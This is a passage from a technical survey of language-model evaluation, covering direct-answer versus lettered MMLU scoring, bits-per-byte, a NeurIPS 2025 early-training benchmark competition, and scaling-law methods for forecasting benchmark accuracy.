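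The paper measured these parts on four benchmarks, with letters and with answer texts, for 49 trained models from two sets in which the tokenizer varied. In all 16 combinations of model set, benchmark and answer format, the decision part accounted for less than half of the difference in BPB between tokenizers. With answer texts, its share ranged from 3% to 46%.

#### How much of this applies within one model family

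The head start is the same at every point along a single training run, and among models of different sizes that share a tokenizer. Every model splits each answer into the same tokens, so BPB can fall only if the predictions improve. The first objection therefore does not affect the scaling curves of one family, or the studies by Heineman and colleagues and Magnusson and colleagues on their own series of models. It does apply to charts that compare several families, and to a family whose developers changed the tokenizer between generations.

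The objection about format applies even with a single tokenizer, because a model can learn what an answer looks like without learning which answer is right. It is uncertain how much of the improvement within a family this explains, since the paper's percentages describe differences between tokenizers. The success of total probability in DataDecide suggests that the share is substantial in small models and that it still carries useful information about the training data. In larger models, where the scores that include distractors did better, there is more reason to look at the decision part separately. Anyone who has scored all the options for direct-answer accuracy can calculate that part and plot it next to BPB without running the model again.

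## Direct-answer versions of MMLU

MMLU's questions come from exams that show students all four options. Direct-answer accuracy and bits-per-byte (BPB) both need a version without the options listed, so researchers remove them from each prompt and score each option's text as a continuation. To compute accuracy, they adjust the scores, usually for length, and take the highest-scoring option as the model's prediction.

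Any solved examples in the prompt have to end in the answer text instead of a letter. The wording of the questions normally stays the same, which can leave references to options that are no longer shown. For example, the full question about the Earth's core that Gu and colleagues use contains the phrase "which of the following materials", and they keep it in their direct-answer prompt although no materials follow.

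Some questions fit the new format less well. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the conversion with a question on k-means clustering, a method for sorting points into groups. The four options are similar lists of coordinates, such as "C1: (3,3), C2: (4,4), C3: (6,6)", so the prediction depends on how much probability the model gives to a few digits.

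### MMLU Var and its relatives

MMLU Var comes from the development of OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, tested the model on MMLU's validation questions throughout its training, using both the usual lettered format with five solved examples and MMLU Var. MMLU Var leaves the answer options out of the prompt and scores the text of each answer per character. It combines results from prompts with zero to five examples into a single score, and "Var" refers to this varying number of examples.

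Muennighoff and colleagues pooled the prompts because this increased the number of test items and gave smoother trends. The validation set has only 1,531 questions, so a score of 35% has a standard error of 1.2 points. If every question appears once with each of the six numbers of examples, there are 9,186 scored answers, and the calculated standard error falls to 0.5 points. That figure is too low, because a model that gets a question right with two examples will usually get it right with three. Pooling does average out changes between right and wrong answers that depend on the prompt, which should make neighbouring checkpoints easier to compare. However, it adds no new questions and takes six times as many model runs.

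In this run, the score on lettered MMLU began to rise at around 1 trillion tokens, a fifth of the way through training. After training, Muennighoff and colleagues switched to the OLMES rule of reporting whichever format scores higher, and the final score of 54.1% came from the lettered format.

Other researchers convert MMLU differently. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung et al., 2026) compared the two formats on 22 finished models, and its sample direct-answer prompt contains only the question, without the word "Answer:". Yagoubi and colleagues' competition adopted the name MMLU-var, but its sample prompt has no solved examples.

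| Version | Solved examples | Adjustment of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0 to 5, pooled | Per character |
| Gu and colleagues | 5 | Per character |
| Lee and colleagues | 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, reported separately | Per token |
| Yagoubi and colleagues | None in the sample prompt | Descriptions differ |

The last entry reflects a disagreement between the organisers' accounts of the competition, which was run by the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. The competition proposal compares training data using length-adjusted accuracy. TII's later retrospective, *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), describes summing the log-likelihoods of an answer's tokens and mentions no adjustment. Two results labelled "MMLU-var" may therefore come from different tests.

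### How much the normalisation matters

Gu and colleagues scored direct-answer MMLU with all four normalisations on their 15 base models. The table gives accuracy in percent for the weakest and the strongest model and the average of all 15:

| Normalisation | Pythia-1B | Llama3-70B | Average | Models on which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 57.2 | 39.5 | 0 |
| Per token | 30.8 | 60.5 | 41.9 | 0 |
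| Per character | 31.1 | 60.7 | 42.2 | 7 |
| Relative to the probability without the question | 32.3 | 59.4 | 42.2 | 8 |

Dividing by the number of characters raised every model's accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points. Dividing by the number of tokens instead changed it by less than a point. MMLU is fairly insensitive to this choice compared with OpenBookQA, where average accuracy rose from 33.0% without normalisation to 54.1% when each answer was scored relative to its probability without the question.

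The relative score and the per-character score tie for the best average, but the relative score came first mostly on the weaker models and the per-character score on the strongest ones. The choice slightly changes the slope of a scaling curve: from Pythia-1B to Llama3-70B, accuracy rises by 29.6 points with the per-character score and by 27.1 points with the relative score. Gu and colleagues chose the per-character score for MMLU because the relative score takes a second computation for every answer and brought no clear benefit. Either would work for a scaling curve if every point uses the same one.

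### A competition on early training

The competition that TII ran from June to October 2025 for the machine learning conference NeurIPS provides the most direct comparison of lettered and direct-answer MMLU as ways to track a model's progress during training. Participants were asked to design tests of scientific knowledge that work on small models early in training. According to TII, 156 people joined, and 12 teams produced at least one working submission.

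Yagoubi and colleagues trained models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. They trained each size in two architectures, a deep one with 32 layers and a wide one with 16. Participants could download the checkpoints up to 200 billion tokens. The organisers withheld the later ones so that nobody could tailor a test to them.

#### The three scores

Half of a test's total score came from its signal quality, which rewards smooth, rising curves over the first 200 billion tokens:

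```
monotonicity    = max( 0, 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) )
autocorrelation = average of |r₁|, |r₂|, |r₃| ... up to a shift of n ÷ 4
signal quality  = 0.5 × monotonicity + 0.5 × autocorrelation
```

Here *n* is the number of checkpoints, and *d* is the difference between a checkpoint's place in training and its place when all checkpoints are sorted by score. If five checkpoints score 26, 27, 29, 28 and 30, the third and fourth are each one place out of order, so Σd² is 2 and monotonicity is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. This measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Madaan and colleagues use "monotonicity" for a different measure, which compares pairs of checkpoints, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.

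For autocorrelation, *r₁* is the correlation between the curve and a copy of itself shifted by one checkpoint, *r₂* is the correlation after a shift of two, and so on. The correlations are strong if high scores tend to follow high scores, and close to zero if the score changes at random.

Neither part depends on how much a score rises. A test where accuracy rises from 25.0% to 25.5% in equal steps gets the same signal quality as one where it rises to 40%. A steadily falling curve gets zero for monotonicity but still gets much of the other half of the measure, because its neighbouring scores are also similar.

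Ranking consistency made up a tenth of the total. For each size, the organisers found which architecture had the higher average score between 100 and 200 billion tokens, then calculated how often the same architecture led at the checkpoints from 220 billion to 1 trillion tokens.

The remaining 40% went to what the organisers call compliance with scientific knowledge. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, one on ordinary web pages and the other on a mixture of educational pages, code, mathematics and other curated text. A test scored higher the more the second model outperformed the first on it.

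#### What the baselines scored

Before the competition, Yagoubi and colleagues applied these measures to existing benchmarks:

| Measure | MMLU-var | Lettered MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU-Pro (a harder successor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | 0.959 | 0.285 | 0.832 | 0.992 | 0.342 |
| Ranking consistency | 0.837 | 0.574 | 0.822 | 0.936 | 0.716 |
| Separation of data mixtures | 0.384 | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
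| Total | 0.717 | 0.360 | 0.655 | 0.590 | 0.243 |

MMLU-var ranked first among all the benchmarks, and signal quality accounts for about 94% of its lead over lettered MMLU. Its curves also separated the three sizes and the two architectures within each size. On lettered MMLU, only the wide 3-billion-parameter model rose above the others, at around 180 billion tokens. This jump came much earlier than in the OLMo and OLMoE runs, which again shows how much it depends on the model and its data.

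The worked example for MMLU-var averages signal quality over the three deep models. If the organisers treated lettered MMLU the same way, its signal quality of 0.285 excludes the one model whose lettered score clearly rose. With that model included, MMLU-var would still have the better signal quality, but perhaps by a smaller margin.

Ranking consistency is weaker evidence. MMLU-var's 0.837 is the average of 1.0 for the 0.5-billion pair, 0.51 for the 1-billion pair and 1.0 for the 3-billion pair. At 1 billion parameters, the architecture that led early on was ahead at only about half of the later checkpoints, no better than chance. The two models may have been equally good, so that no test could have given a stable order. One pair per size is not enough to distinguish that explanation from a fault in the test. Consistency also compares a test only with its own later results, so a test with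 a lasting bias towards one architecture would score well.

MMLU-var did not separate data mixtures better than lettered MMLU, which scored slightly higher. These numbers are hard to interpret because the published formula is a plain difference in scores, yet a lead of 38 points over a model at chance would put a 1-billion-parameter model above Llama3-70B's direct-answer score. The organisers call the gap "normalized", so they must have rescaled the results in a way that the formula omits.

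Lettered MMLU might have separated the two models because the one trained on curated text had begun to learn the letter task, or because the two models preferred different letters, which can produce a gap of several points without any difference in knowledge. MMLU-Pro, which also tests academic knowledge, got a zero. We can't tell whether a test measures science from one pair of models that score close to chance.

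### Reasons to reformulate, and their limits

The main reason to use a direct-answer version of MMLU is that its score starts to improve earlier in training. Developers who relied on lettered MMLU during the OLMoE run would have had no useful measure of progress for a trillion tokens. TII argues that choices about data, architecture and training settings in the first few hundred billion tokens have an outsized effect on the final model, so early scores are valuable.

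An early measurement only helps if it predicts something the developer will care about later, and the evidence for this differs by type of decision. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models' direct-answer scores often identify the better collection of training data. For choosing between architectures, the early order held in two of the competition's three pairs of models.

Direct-answer scores also vary less. The signal quality in the competition is evidence of this, and Madaan and colleagues found that random seeds affect direct-answer scores less than lettered scores. But a steady score is not necessarily relevant. HellaSwag had the smoothest curves of all the benchmarks in the competition, yet it did not separate the two data mixtures. It would be of little use to a developer who wants to know whether a model is learning science.

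#### Less practice with exams

A third reason is that direct-answer scores depend less on how much exam-style text a model has seen. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the direct-answer format for this reason. The paper cites experiments by DeepSeek in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised results on benchmarks such as MMLU by more than 10 points, but did not change results on TriviaQA, where a model must produce the answer itself. These results agree with the fine-tuning experiments of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

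Huang and colleagues tested whether models that compress text better also do better on benchmarks. They measured compression in bits per character on recent web pages, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Across 19 general-purpose models from different developers, the correlation between bits per character and direct-answer MMLU scores was −0.890. It is negative because fewer bits mean better compression. On textbooks, which are closer to MMLU's subject matter, the correlation was −0.930.

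These figures show that direct-answer MMLU tracks general skill at predicting text, even across models with different tokenizers and training data. They are weaker evidence about which format better measures knowledge. Direct-answer accuracy and compression are both calculated from the probabilities of running text, so they should agree to some extent. A lettered score could agree less well with compression because of training on exam-style questions, or because it reflects a useful ability to compare options.

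Direct-answer scoring also has sensitivities of its own. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than 2 billion parameters before and after quantization. On HaluEval, a test in which the model has to prefer a correct answer to an invented one, a single model gave these results:

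| Scoring of SmolLM2-1.7B | Change in accuracy after 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|
| Answer texts, averaged over tokens | +9.8 points |
| Answer texts, summed | +0.8 points |
| Letters, original order of options | −13.6 points |
| Letters, averaged over two orders | −7.3 points |

All the changes except the second were statistically significant. The same compression of the same model can look helpful, harmless or harmful depending on the scoring. Across the models and tests in the comparison, the effects measured with letters and with answer texts had a correlation of only 0.10, whereas random noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.77. Averaging the lettered scores over rotations of the options did not remove the disagreement.

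Abbas and colleagues describe the problem with a simple equation:

```
measured change = true change + change in the test's own error
```

A constant error can make a change look smaller, but only an error that itself changes can create or reverse one. The study concerns finished small models and not MMLU, but the equation applies equally to two checkpoints. When a model learns the letter task, the error of the lettered score shrinks, and the measured gain exceeds the gain in knowledge. A direct-answer score avoids this error but may acquire another, for instance if a change in the training data makes long answers more probable. There is no outside standard for judging which format has the smaller error at a given moment, so a large disagreement between them is a reason to investigate rather than to trust the direct-answer result by default.

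#### Questions that need their options

Some questions change or lose their meaning when the options are removed. For example, whether "none of the above" is correct depends on the other three options, which are no longer in the prompt. The answer's score then depends on how often that phrase follows similar questions. "All of the above" and options such as "both A and C" have the same problem.

Only some questions that begin "Which of the following" still work in direct-answer form. The one about Earth's core does, because it has one natural answer. "Which of the following statements is true?" has countless correct answers, and nothing in the question indicates which one the benchmark uses. "Which of the following statements is false?" may be worse, since a model that has learned the facts may well assign more probability to true statements than to the false one scored as correct.

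BPB on the gold answer has the same weakness. The score for "none of the above" measures how familiar the phrase is, and it can improve without any gain in knowledge.

When scoring direct answers rather than letters, evaluators also need to check whether the prompt already contains the text of the gold answer. If it does, the model can give that text a high probability just by repeating it. Yagoubi and colleagues found the gold answer in the prompt for 82% of the questions in SciQ, a science test that supplies a passage with each question, and decided to exclude such questions from submissions.

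A compromise is to list the options but score their full texts. Gu and colleagues note that this hybrid makes length less of a problem, because after the first few words of an option the rest is nearly certain. Its results usually fall between those of the two main formats. In tests reported for FineWeb, a large collection of web text, the hybrid did worse. The model doesn't have to name a letter, but it still has to compare the options in its prompt, which may be too hard for it early in training.

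#### Levelling off

Direct-answer scores rise as models improve, but more slowly than lettered ones. Gu and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy with letters rises from 46.2% for Llama2-7B to 79.8% for Llama3-70B, a gain of 33.6 points. With answer texts, it rises from 44.4% to 60.7%, a gain of 16.3 points.

Questions that can't be answered without their options can explain only part of this difference. If Llama3-70B guessed at random on all of them and did as well on the rest as it does when answering with letters, they would have to make up about 35% of MMLU to lower its score from 79.8% to 60.7%. Rare wording and being unable to compare options probably account for much of the difference.

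The size of a measured improvement can depend heavily on the format. OLMo-7B-0424 scored 26.1 points higher than OLMo-7B with answer letters, but 1.9 points higher with answer texts. The 26.1-point gain partly reflects learning the letter task, while the 1.9-point gain may miss knowledge that a model shows only when it can compare the options.

#### A different test under the same name

Published MMLU scores almost always use the lettered format. Comparing Llama3-70B's direct-answer score of 60.7% with Llama3-8B's lettered score of 66.6% would make the smaller model look better. Direct-answer scores should therefore have a separate name and be compared only with scores from the same conversion.

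### Which tasks favour which format

The results of Lee and colleagues show how far the better format depends on the benchmark. They tested models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without solved examples. The average accuracies, in percent, include these:

| Benchmark | Letters | Answer texts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
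| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |

Using answer letters gave better results on exam-style questions, while using the answer texts worked better on text-continuation tasks. Solved examples narrowed the gaps but often didn't close them, even when there were ten. For finished models like these, MMLU is clearly one of the tasks where letters work better.

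Which format gives the higher score depends on the model's training stage and strength as well as on the task. Eight of the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested did better on MMLU with answer texts, because most of the eight could hardly answer with letters. On PIQA, with five examples, Llama3-70B scored 91.6% with letters and 83.1% with answer texts, the reverse of the average in the table.

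Lee and colleagues also tried to choose the format separately for each question. Their grammatical rules gave a question the direct-answer format only if an option completed it as a natural sentence. They labelled a sample of questions by these rules and trained a small classifier on the labels. On MMLU, choosing formats this way lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on average compared with using each model's better format throughout, and none of the 22 models gained. On OpenBookQA, the loss was 17 points. How natural a format seems to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will answer correctly in it.

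A second classifier learned from labels that recorded which format had worked better for the models on each training question. It raised accuracy by 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA, but lowered it by 1.2 points on MMLU. The gains should be treated with caution because the classifier's input includes the position of the gold answer. It could learn to choose the letter format whenever the gold answer is beside a letter the model tends to pick. That would raise the score without measuring any more knowledge, and a test that uses the correct answer to decide how to ask the question is unfair. On MMLU, using one format for all questions worked better than either way of mixing them.

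### A procedure for following a model through training

Both formats are worth running at every checkpoint. The direct-answer format requires four scored answers per question, while the lettered format needs only one prediction, so adding it costs comparatively little. What should change during training is which score guides decisions:

| Stage | Score to decide by | Purpose of the other format |
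|---|---|---|
| Small models and early checkpoints | Direct-answer accuracy, together with BPB | Letters show when the model starts to learn the format |
| Some of the compared models have left chance with letters | Direct-answer accuracy | Letters show which models have learned the format |
| All compared models are clearly above chance with letters | Lettered accuracy | Answer texts show whether a gain is limited to letters |
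| Finished model | Lettered accuracy with five examples | Answer texts link the result to the training curve |

Developers should settle the details of the direct-answer version before training starts and not change them afterwards. The per-character score and five fixed examples are a reasonable default. Small changes in wording are a minor risk. When Gu and colleagues varied the prompt and the examples for five models on three other benchmarks, the average over the variants differed from the original score by at most 1.4 points. A difference of that size can still distort a comparison between neighbouring checkpoints if the prompt changes during training.

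A simple text search can find questions with options such as "none of the above" and questions about which statement is true or false. Removing them from the direct-answer version gives a cleaner score. Anyone who removes them should also calculate lettered accuracy on the remaining questions, so that both curves cover the same material, and keep the full lettered test for comparison with published results.

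Saving the log-probability and length of every option at every checkpoint lets researchers compute the other length-based normalisations, the gold answer's share and BPB later without rerunning the model. The score relative to an option's probability without the question also requires computing that probability.

Switching to the lettered format needs the most care. A model that always answers D gets about 27% on the MMLU test set, so a lettered score of 26% or 27% is not evidence of progress. A sensible rule is to wait to switch until the lettered score has stayed above 28% for several checkpoints in a row, or above about 29% on the smaller validation set, where chance variation is larger. The model's answers should also be spread over all four letters.

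From that point, the two scores should remain separate lines on the chart. If two models rank differently under the two formats during this period, developers can briefly fine-tune both on the same lettered practice questions, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, and retest them. If the order is still unclear, it is safer to treat the models as tied than to pick the format that favours one of them.

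A published result should state the format, the number of solved examples, the normalisation, the question set and how many questions were removed from it. For a training curve, it should also give the token count at which the lettered score rose above chance, so that readers can tell which part of the lettered curve gives information about the model's knowledge.

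## Predicting accuracy from bits-per-byte

Developers often want to predict a large model's benchmark accuracy before training it. Because the accuracy of small models is often a poor guide, they can instead extrapolate the small models' bits-per-byte (BPB) on the gold answers to the large model, then convert the predicted BPB into accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues developed this two-step method for individual benchmarks in the direct-answer format.

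### The two steps

The first step predicts BPB from the size of the model and the amount of training text, with the formula that Heineman and colleagues later used:

```
L(N, D) = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E
```

*L* is the average BPB of the gold answers. As before, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the BPB that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The first term is the part of BPB that falls as the model grows, and the second is the part that falls with more training text. *A* and *B* set the size of these parts, and *α* and *β* set how fast they shrink.

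The second step turns BPB into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

```
accuracy(L) = a ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (L − L₀))) + b
```

*L₀* is the BPB at the curve's midpoint, where it is steepest, and *k* sets that steepness (*e* is the constant 2.718). *b* is the accuracy the curve approaches at low BPB, and *a*, which is negative, is the change from *b* to chance accuracy. With *b* = 1.00 and *a* = −0.75, the curve stays between 25% and 100%.

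Suppose that a series of small models has given the invented values *A* = 60, *B* = 100, *α* = *β* = 0.25 and *E* = 0.30 for the first formula, and *a* = −0.75, *b* = 1.00, *k* = 8 and *L₀* = 0.70 for the second. The planned model has 8.1 billion parameters and will train on 1 trillion tokens. Raising a number to the power 0.25 means taking its fourth root, which is 300 for the parameters and 1,000 for the tokens:

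```
L        = 60 ÷ 300 + 100 ÷ 1,000 + 0.30             = 0.60
accuracy = −0.75 ÷ (1 + e^(−8 × (0.60 − 0.70))) + 1.00
         = −0.75 ÷ 3.23 + 1.00                       = 0.77
```

The forecast accuracy is 77%. The same formulas give a BPB of 1.40 and an accuracy of 25.3% for a model with 100 million parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens. They give a BPB of 0.80 and an accuracy of 48.3% for a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 62.5 billion tokens.

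How much an error in the first step matters depends on where the model lands on the S-curve. The table shows what happens if the true BPB turns out to be 0.03 higher than predicted:

| Predicted BPB | Forecast accuracy | Accuracy at the true BPB | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 25.3% | 25.2% | 0.1 |
| 1.00 | 31.2% | 30.0% | 1.2 |
| 0.70 | 62.5% | 58.0% | 4.5 |
| 0.60 | 76.7% | 72.7% | 4.0 |
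| 0.35 | 95.7% | 94.6% | 1.1 |

At the steepest point, the slope is *k* times the absolute value of *a*, divided by 4, which here is 1.5 points of accuracy for every 0.01 of BPB. In the curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted to real benchmarks, an error of 0.01 in BPB changes the predicted accuracy by up to 2.3 points on HellaSwag, 0.9 on MMLU and 0.5 on CommonsenseQA.

Errors have little effect on the flat lower part of the curve, but data from that part is poor for fitting the curve. If every small model scores about 25%, many different values of *k* and *L₀* fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts for the large model.

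### A ladder of small models

Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on two versions of Ai2's OLMo 2, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models on the same data mixture, one for each combination of four sizes (from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and four training lengths (20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter). Training all 16 took 3.2% of the compute used for the 7B model, 1.3% of that used for the 13B model, and just under 1% of the two combined.

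For the first step, they averaged BPB over the last five checkpoints of each small model. For the second, they used about 1,400 checkpoints from all stages of training, smoothed the scores and dropped the first tenth of each run. To prevent a bad fit when small models did poorly, they also added an artificial data point of 100% accuracy at a BPB of zero, so the top of each curve is largely an assumption.

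They fitted both formulas separately for each of eight benchmarks. The table gives the error in the BPB forecast for the 7B model and the final errors in accuracy for both models:

| Benchmark | Questions | BPB error, 7B | Accuracy error, 7B | Accuracy error, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.3% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.3% | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2.0% | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |
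| SocialIQA | 1,954 | 4.3% | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 11.7% | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 1.3% | 5.2 points | 3.7 points |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 13.3% | 8.0 points | 10.0 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 7.0% | 10.4 points | 11.1 points |

The forecasts came within about 2 points on the first four benchmarks. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model.

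How much each step contributes to the error varies by benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, the BPB forecast was far off, but the S-curve is so shallow that this added only about 3 points of error. On OpenBookQA, the BPB forecast was nearly right, but the conversion to accuracy failed. On the two ARC benchmarks, the first step predicted too high a BPB and the second too low an accuracy, so the errors added up.

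In the fitted formulas for ARC-Challenge, *E* is a BPB of 0.65, which the S-curve converts into an accuracy of about 68%. By these formulas, no model trained on this mixture could do better, however large. Llama3-70B had already scored 69.0% on the same benchmark with answer texts in the tests by Gu and colleagues. Such a low ceiling suggests that fitting to the small models' scores made *E* too high, and this could have been noticed before the large models existed.

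Bhagia and colleagues attribute the larger errors mainly to noise. They measured how much the BPB of their largest small model varied over its last ten checkpoints, on these eight benchmarks and on BoolQ and WinoGrande, which they had left out as too noisy. Across the ten benchmarks, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the second step's error for the 7B model. That figure depends heavily on WinoGrande, which had both the noisiest BPB and by far the largest error. Without it, the correlation is only about 0.33, so noise is a weaker explanation than 0.82 suggests. Forecasts are also hard to judge by their final error alone, because errors in the two steps can partly cancel. On BoolQ, the steps missed by 11.4% and 4.3%, but the final forecast missed by only 1.8%.

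#### Other quantities in the middle

Accuracy depends on the distractors, but BPB on the gold answer ignores them, so Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that compares the gold answer with the other options. This loss made the second step more accurate on average, but the final error on MMLU rose to 9.0 points for the 7B model and 10.4 for the 13B model. The loss varies so little that small errors in predicting it become large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%.

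Loss on ordinary web text predicted accuracy better than expected. For the 7B model, using it cut the prediction errors on ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy to about 1 point each. For both models, its average error over the eight benchmarks was smaller than BPB's. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend BPB on the gold answers as a general rule, because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two benchmarks with the most questions, and because web text may have little in common with the subject of a new benchmark.

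Forecasts were less accurate when the ladder of small models used less compute. When it used only 0.1% of the 7B model's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder improved the forecasts more than training the small ones for longer.

#### Lettered accuracy

For the lettered format, the method fails when it relies on the small ladder models alone, because they all score near chance with letters and provide nothing to fit the second step to. Bhagia and colleagues looked at checkpoints of the two large models instead. Lettered accuracy stayed at chance, then rose rapidly at the same point in training on every benchmark, and afterwards grew slowly. No S-curve fits all three phases. The rapid rise came at about 70,000 steps (roughly 290 billion tokens) for the 7B model and about 20,000 steps (roughly 170 billion tokens) for the 13B model.

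They then fitted the curve for MMLU only to checkpoints from the slow third phase. This predicted the final lettered scores to within 0.3 and 0.4 points, but it required about half of the 7B model's training run and a quarter of the 13B model's, which is too late to help decide whether to start training. The two models also needed separate curves because they had different lettered accuracies at the same BPB, even though they had trained on the same data.

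### Two earlier forecasts

Bhagia and colleagues took the S-curve from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which forecasts the ARC-Challenge accuracy of a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta's researchers trained small models with up to 10²² FLOPs and fitted a linear relation between compute and the length-adjusted log-likelihood of the correct answers. They then fitted an S-curve relating log-likelihood to accuracy. The large model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 3,800 times as much as the largest small model, and the forecast only slightly underestimated its accuracy.

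To fit the S-curve, Meta also used the older Llama 2 models, which supplied points on the upper part of the curve that the small models were too weak to reach. The forecast therefore assumed that both generations follow the same curve, despite their different tokenizers and training data. That seems to have been roughly true for ARC-Challenge, but one benchmark and one target model are weak evidence for a general rule.

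The other forecast gave up on individual benchmarks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, a paper that had circulated since 2024, predicted the average share of wrong answers over 17 tasks. They started from the loss on C4, a collection of web pages, rather than from BPB on the answers:

```
average error = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)
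```

The constants *ε*, *k* and *γ* come from the small models. With a twentieth of the compute, this predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters extremely well. Single tasks were another matter. The table gives the relative error of the forecasts for three versions of that model, each trained on a different collection of text:

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag |
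|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 79.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 25.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 82.0% |

A forecast of average accuracy can be excellent even when the forecasts for most individual tasks are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The RedPajama result also depended heavily on the largest of the small models, which had 1.4 billion parameters. When Gadre and colleagues left it out, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They had included only tasks on which a small model already scored at least 10 points above chance, so the 17 tasks did not include MMLU.

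### Predicting accuracy from compute alone

If two steps mean two sources of error, it may be better to skip BPB. Bhagia and colleagues tried this by merging their two formulas into one with seven constants, and the average error rose above 30 points. A much simpler formula works better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted only two constants for each benchmark:

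```
−log Q = A ÷ C^α
```

*C* is training compute and *Q* is accuracy. The formula holds for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, which was 20 in the study. The ratio must be fixed because a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little text can use the same compute but perform differently.

On its own, the formula lets accuracy fall to zero, whereas a guessing model still gets some multiple-choice questions right. Krajewski and colleagues therefore first rescale accuracy so that chance becomes 0:

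```
Q = (measured accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)
```

With four options, a measured accuracy of 40% gives *Q* = (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.20. If *α* is 0.2, ten times as much compute multiplies −log *Q* by 0.63. This raises *Q* to 0.36, or a measured accuracy of 52%, and another factor of ten raises accuracy to 65%. The researchers estimated chance accuracy from ten tiny models instead of assuming 25%, which is sensible because a model without knowledge does not always score exactly that.

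The study covers twelve benchmarks and 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. In their comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the two-step method with an S-curve. They attribute the difference to the second step amplifying errors from the first.

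This doesn't settle which method is better for large extrapolations. The 7B and 13B targets of Bhagia and colleagues used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model in their ladder, compared with 6.7 times here. Their ladder also covered several ratios of tokens to parameters. Krajewski and colleagues extended the direct formula to other ratios by replacing its right-hand side with *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*. With this version, the average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points.

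Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct method only to scores at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method therefore cannot use results from models that are still guessing, which rules out forecasting lettered MMLU from small training runs. MMLU is not among the twelve benchmarks. The researchers also assume in their formula that accuracy would reach 100% with unlimited compute, but they describe a variant with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain faulty questions.

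More recently, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives small models hints of varying strength so that they score above zero. It fits accuracy as a function of compute and hint strength, then forecasts accuracy on the original benchmark by setting hint strength to zero. A curve fitted only to the same small models' scores without hints overestimated the larger models' accuracy.

### Modelling the difficulty of each question

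The formulas so far treat a benchmark as one object. Truong and colleagues instead borrow item response theory from the study of human exams, where it separates the ability of the person from the difficulty of the question:

```
P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d × (θ − z)))
θ          = a × log(compute) + b
```

*θ* is the model's ability, *z* is the question's difficulty and *d* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The predicted accuracy on a benchmark is the average of these probabilities over its questions.

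This explains why benchmarks have differently shaped curves. If *d* = 1 and every question has difficulty 0, average accuracy climbs from 27% to 73% as ability rises from −1 to 1. If half the questions have difficulty −3 and the other half 3, it climbs only from 45% to 55%, because the model already answered most of the easy half correctly and still gets most of the hard half wrong.

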